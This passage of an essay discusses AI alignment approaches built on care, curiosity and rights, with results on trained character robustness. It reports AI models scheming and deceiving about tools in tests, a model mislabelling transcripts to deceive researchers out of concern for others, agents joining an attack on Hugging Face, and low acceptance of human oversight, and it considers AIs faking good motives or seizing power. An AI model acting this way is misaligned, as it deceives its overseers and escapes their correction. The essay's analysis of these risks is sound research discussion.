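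The model still behaved badly in many of the harder tests. In one set of results, scheming fell from 68.0% to 39.4% and deception about tools fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. These tests are built to provoke such behaviour and don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. On 16 tests based on real conversations with users, the model did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

#### How much of it lasts

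A good character is of limited use if the next instruction or round of training removes it. When the researchers told both models to play a bad doctor, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to play a careful doctor helped both about equally, so the trained model wasn't simply ignoring instructions.

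They then trained a model on bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, with and without the earlier reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall without it | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health, professional questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

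The model became a bad doctor almost as easily, but the damage spread much less. However, the model in the left-hand column had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well. They also warn that a method that makes good traits hard to remove could also make bad ones hard to remove.

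None of this shows that w has increased inside the model. A grader rewarded replies that looked honest and fair, and an indifferent agent that knew what the grader liked would have written the same replies. Good conduct also spread from health to programming, where nobody was rewarding it, which makes this explanation less likely. A stronger test would give the model something to gain by harming people, hide the fact that it is a test, and measure how large the gain has to be before the model harms them.

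### When care overrides people

An AI that did care about others would bring a different danger, because it might deceive people out of concern for someone else. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived researchers for this reason when it put false labels on transcripts to protect people from surveillance. An AI that maximised everyone's welfare would often have reasons like this to deceive.

Suppose such an AI plans a town's roads. Knocking down one family's house to make room for a road would raise the welfare of 500 neighbours by 1 unit each and lower the family's by 100, so total welfare would rise by 400. An AI with no concern for anyone would have no reason to knock down the house. Any positive w gives it a reason, and a larger w makes that reason stronger, because w multiplies the neighbours' gains as well as the family's loss.

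The neighbours could buy the house instead. If each gave up 0.3 units, the family would receive 150 and end up 50 better off, and each neighbour would still gain 0.7. Total welfare rises by 400 either way, so an agent that considers only the total is indifferent between buying the house and seizing it, and will seize it if negotiating takes any effort.

A utilitarian can reply that the calculation omits the fear of neighbours who see a house seized and worry about losing their own. If that fear outweighs the benefit of the road, the AI will leave the family alone. But this protection, like the refunds that kept the headphone agent honest, fails if nobody finds out or if the AI is persuasive enough to make everyone content with what it did.

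Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of AI, argued in 2020 that the problem goes deeper than the choice of objective, because reinforcement learning commits a system to a crude form of utilitarianism by having it maximise a total. I think this goes too far, since U in the formula E[U | a] can score anything, and a designer could give points for kept promises or for choices that people made themselves. Her warning does apply to any developer who equates benefiting humanity with raising a number and doesn't ask who is made worse off.

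#### Consent and rights

One answer is to require consent. The AI may build the road only if the family agrees to sell, however much the neighbours would gain in total. This side constraint protects the family, but it also lets one stubborn owner block a hospital, which is why most countries allow compulsory purchase with compensation and a right of appeal. Babies and future people cannot consent at all. Consent also gives little protection if a much cleverer agent can talk anyone into anything, so a second rule is needed against manipulation.

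Rights are less demanding because they protect only certain things, such as a person's body and freedom, and leave the rest open to trade-offs. The AI could move a bus stop without asking every passenger, but it could never put anyone on a drip. Someone still has to decide what the rights are and how much risk of violating them is acceptable. Carlsmith's niceness differs from both because the family's wish to stay is itself a reason for the AI to leave the house alone, whether or not staying is good for them.

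#### Supporting people's own aims

Good carers often face this conflict. Rousse discusses the writer Brian Christian's point that a carer sometimes has to act against what a person wants in the moment for their overall good. This is normal for the parent of a small child, but if a powerful AI treated adults this way indefinitely, it would be a benevolent tyranny. Rousse also draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks a good carer has no fixed result in mind and helps the other person become able to run their own life.

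Rousse's own concern is what Russell calls human enfeeblement, the danger that people who leave everything to machines will forget how to manage without them. Rousse thinks they could lose something more basic, the ability to care about things. He divides this ability into four skills: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. People practise putting what matters into words when an AI helps them work out what is bothering them, but lose that practice when it writes their complaint for them.

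These are criteria for designers, and Rousse hasn't tested them on a system. They also don't require the AI to care about others. An indifferent assistant could meet all four if its owner built it that way, and would stop meeting them if its owner found that dependent customers paid more.

In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed giving AI the objective of preserving and increasing human power. By power they mean roughly what Turner and colleagues meant, the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Their measure gives extra weight to people who have little power, and the AI maximises it only softly. Heitzig and Potham worked out how to calculate the measure in a model of the world and examined what it would lead an AI to do in simple situations. The proposal is a design with some early analysis, and is still a long way from a method for training language models.

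It deals well with the heroin drip, because a person strapped to a table can achieve almost nothing. It also spares the AI from having to decide what people ought to want. But it adds up a total, so the family may still lose its house if the road gives 500 neighbours enough new options. People also don't always want more options. Someone who wants to enter a monastery for life is trying to give options up, and an AI that valued them for her might put obstacles in her way.

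Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would rather no AI were in a position to weigh up a whole population. Her "6-Pack of Care" draws on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and people's needs. It proposes many small AI systems, each serving one community. Each system would have fixed limits on its resources and would expire on a set date unless the community renewed it. Tang compares these systems to the local spirits of Shinto, where the guardian of a river has no ambition to run the forest. The people a system serves would decide what counts as harm and could appeal against its actions.

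This proposal is more about designing institutions than designing AI minds. Taiwan has used software to find common ground in public disputes, such as the one over Uber. This is good evidence that technology can help people deliberate, but not that limited AIs could withstand an unlimited one. Tang answers that societies should invest in technology that makes defence easier than attack. A community can also use its local system to mistreat outsiders or its own minorities, so the rights that protect individuals still have to come from somewhere else.

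### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Some people hope to avoid having to teach an AI to care about others. When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest course was to build an AI that was as curious as possible and tried to understand the universe. He argued that it would be on humanity's side because a universe with humans is much more interesting than one without them.

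The blogger Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might learn more by putting people in strange situations or dissecting them than by letting them live comfortably. It might also find another creature, or a simulation, more interesting than human beings.

Curiosity also has diminishing returns. Suppose that what an AI can learn from studying n people grows as the logarithm of n. The AI could then do without all but a million of the world's eight billion people and still learn about 61% as much. If it could use the other people's land and energy to learn something else, it would have a reason to take those resources. The exact curve is my assumption, but any subject becomes less surprising as one sees more examples.

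Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different doubt in "Curiosity Isn't Convergent". People enjoy finding things out, but an AI doesn't have to. It can calculate how much a piece of information is likely to help with its goal and look for it only when it is worth the effort. Byrnes likewise says that any agent with a goal has an instrumental reason to avoid confusion. So training an AI to be very good at research won't necessarily make it value discovery for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser would study people closely for as long as they might get in its way, and would stop once it could predict them.

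Byrnes hopes that a love of understanding, combined with human-like social drives, will make his truth-seeking nerd honest with people. He doesn't expect it to spare people because they are interesting, and he thinks the love of understanding does nothing for safety without the social drives.

Ben Goertzel hopes more broadly that a mind without fixed goals, one that keeps remaking itself through exchange with its surroundings, would never become a fanatic. Doctor and colleagues take a similar view, admiring the bodhisattva for accepting a task with no end state. An AI of this kind would be unlikely to make paperclips forever. But the same freedom to change could lead it to abandon kindness, and the exchange that shapes it might not always include people.

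Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma. Unless somebody fixes certain values in an AI, such as the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what it will want after a century of new ideas. But fixing them prevents the AI from improving on its makers' morality, and the fixed values may break down in a world they never imagined. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards leaving values open, partly because human societies have always done so. The comparison is reasonable, but no one person has ever been able to act on a change of values without anyone else's cooperation.

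### How human-like the motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is safe only if it cares about exactly what people care about. If they are right, the outlook is poor. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will produce a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn reward, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and build a world that has no value to us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts much of this argument but draws a different conclusion.

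He isn't sure the drives will be so alien. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic success, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, however, learn what "honest" and "harmless" mean early in their training, before developers try to give them goals. Knowing what a word means isn't the same as caring about it, as the Nanny with her drips shows, but it gives developers something to aim the training at.

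Carlsmith also thinks that worried people sometimes count only the evidence that supports their worry. If they treat a chatbot's strange outburst as a sign that alignment is hard, they should treat the lack of more outbursts as a sign that it is easier than they feared. The misconduct he knows of had motives that are easy to understand, such as finishing a task or protecting someone. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, since the agents were trying to pass a test, but it also shows that an ordinary motive can lead to a lot of harm.

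He mainly argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if we don't ask it to run the world. He grants that an AI pursuing long-term outcomes with all its strength needs almost perfect values. But he thinks small errors matter much less in an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or seize power, because its safety depends on which actions it rejects. He compares it to image-recognition software, which is reliable enough for many uses even though tiny changes that no person would notice can fool it, so it evidently doesn't see as we do. An AI could likewise refuse to seize power for reasons we would find bizarre and still be safe, as long as it refused whenever it actually had the chance.

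This changes how much the proposals for care need to achieve. An AI that cared modestly about people and dependably refused to manipulate them would be safer than one that loved humanity but lacked that refusal. Carlsmith doesn't think even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would clearly be the best outcome, and would prefer people to keep making the important decisions with AI's help. Byrnes, by contrast, is skeptical of obedient assistants. He expects an AI that wants to be helpful to tell people what they like to hear, and he doubts that it would be much use against a dangerous AI built by someone else.

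Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument leaves some problems unsolved. An AI that also has some long-term goals may look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. It may pretend to have good motives during training. Its refusals also have to hold the first time it has a real opportunity to seize power, and nobody can safely rehearse that situation. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do then. He calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "extremely dangerous", and hopes that people will have to do it only briefly, with AIs that are not yet too capable.

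Developers can measure such refusals, and so far the results are not reassuring. Most of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face although they knew it was wrong. In the model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained, the score for willingness to accept correction and human oversight rose from 0.264 to 0.468, but it was still nearly equal to the lowest score among the seven traits they tested.
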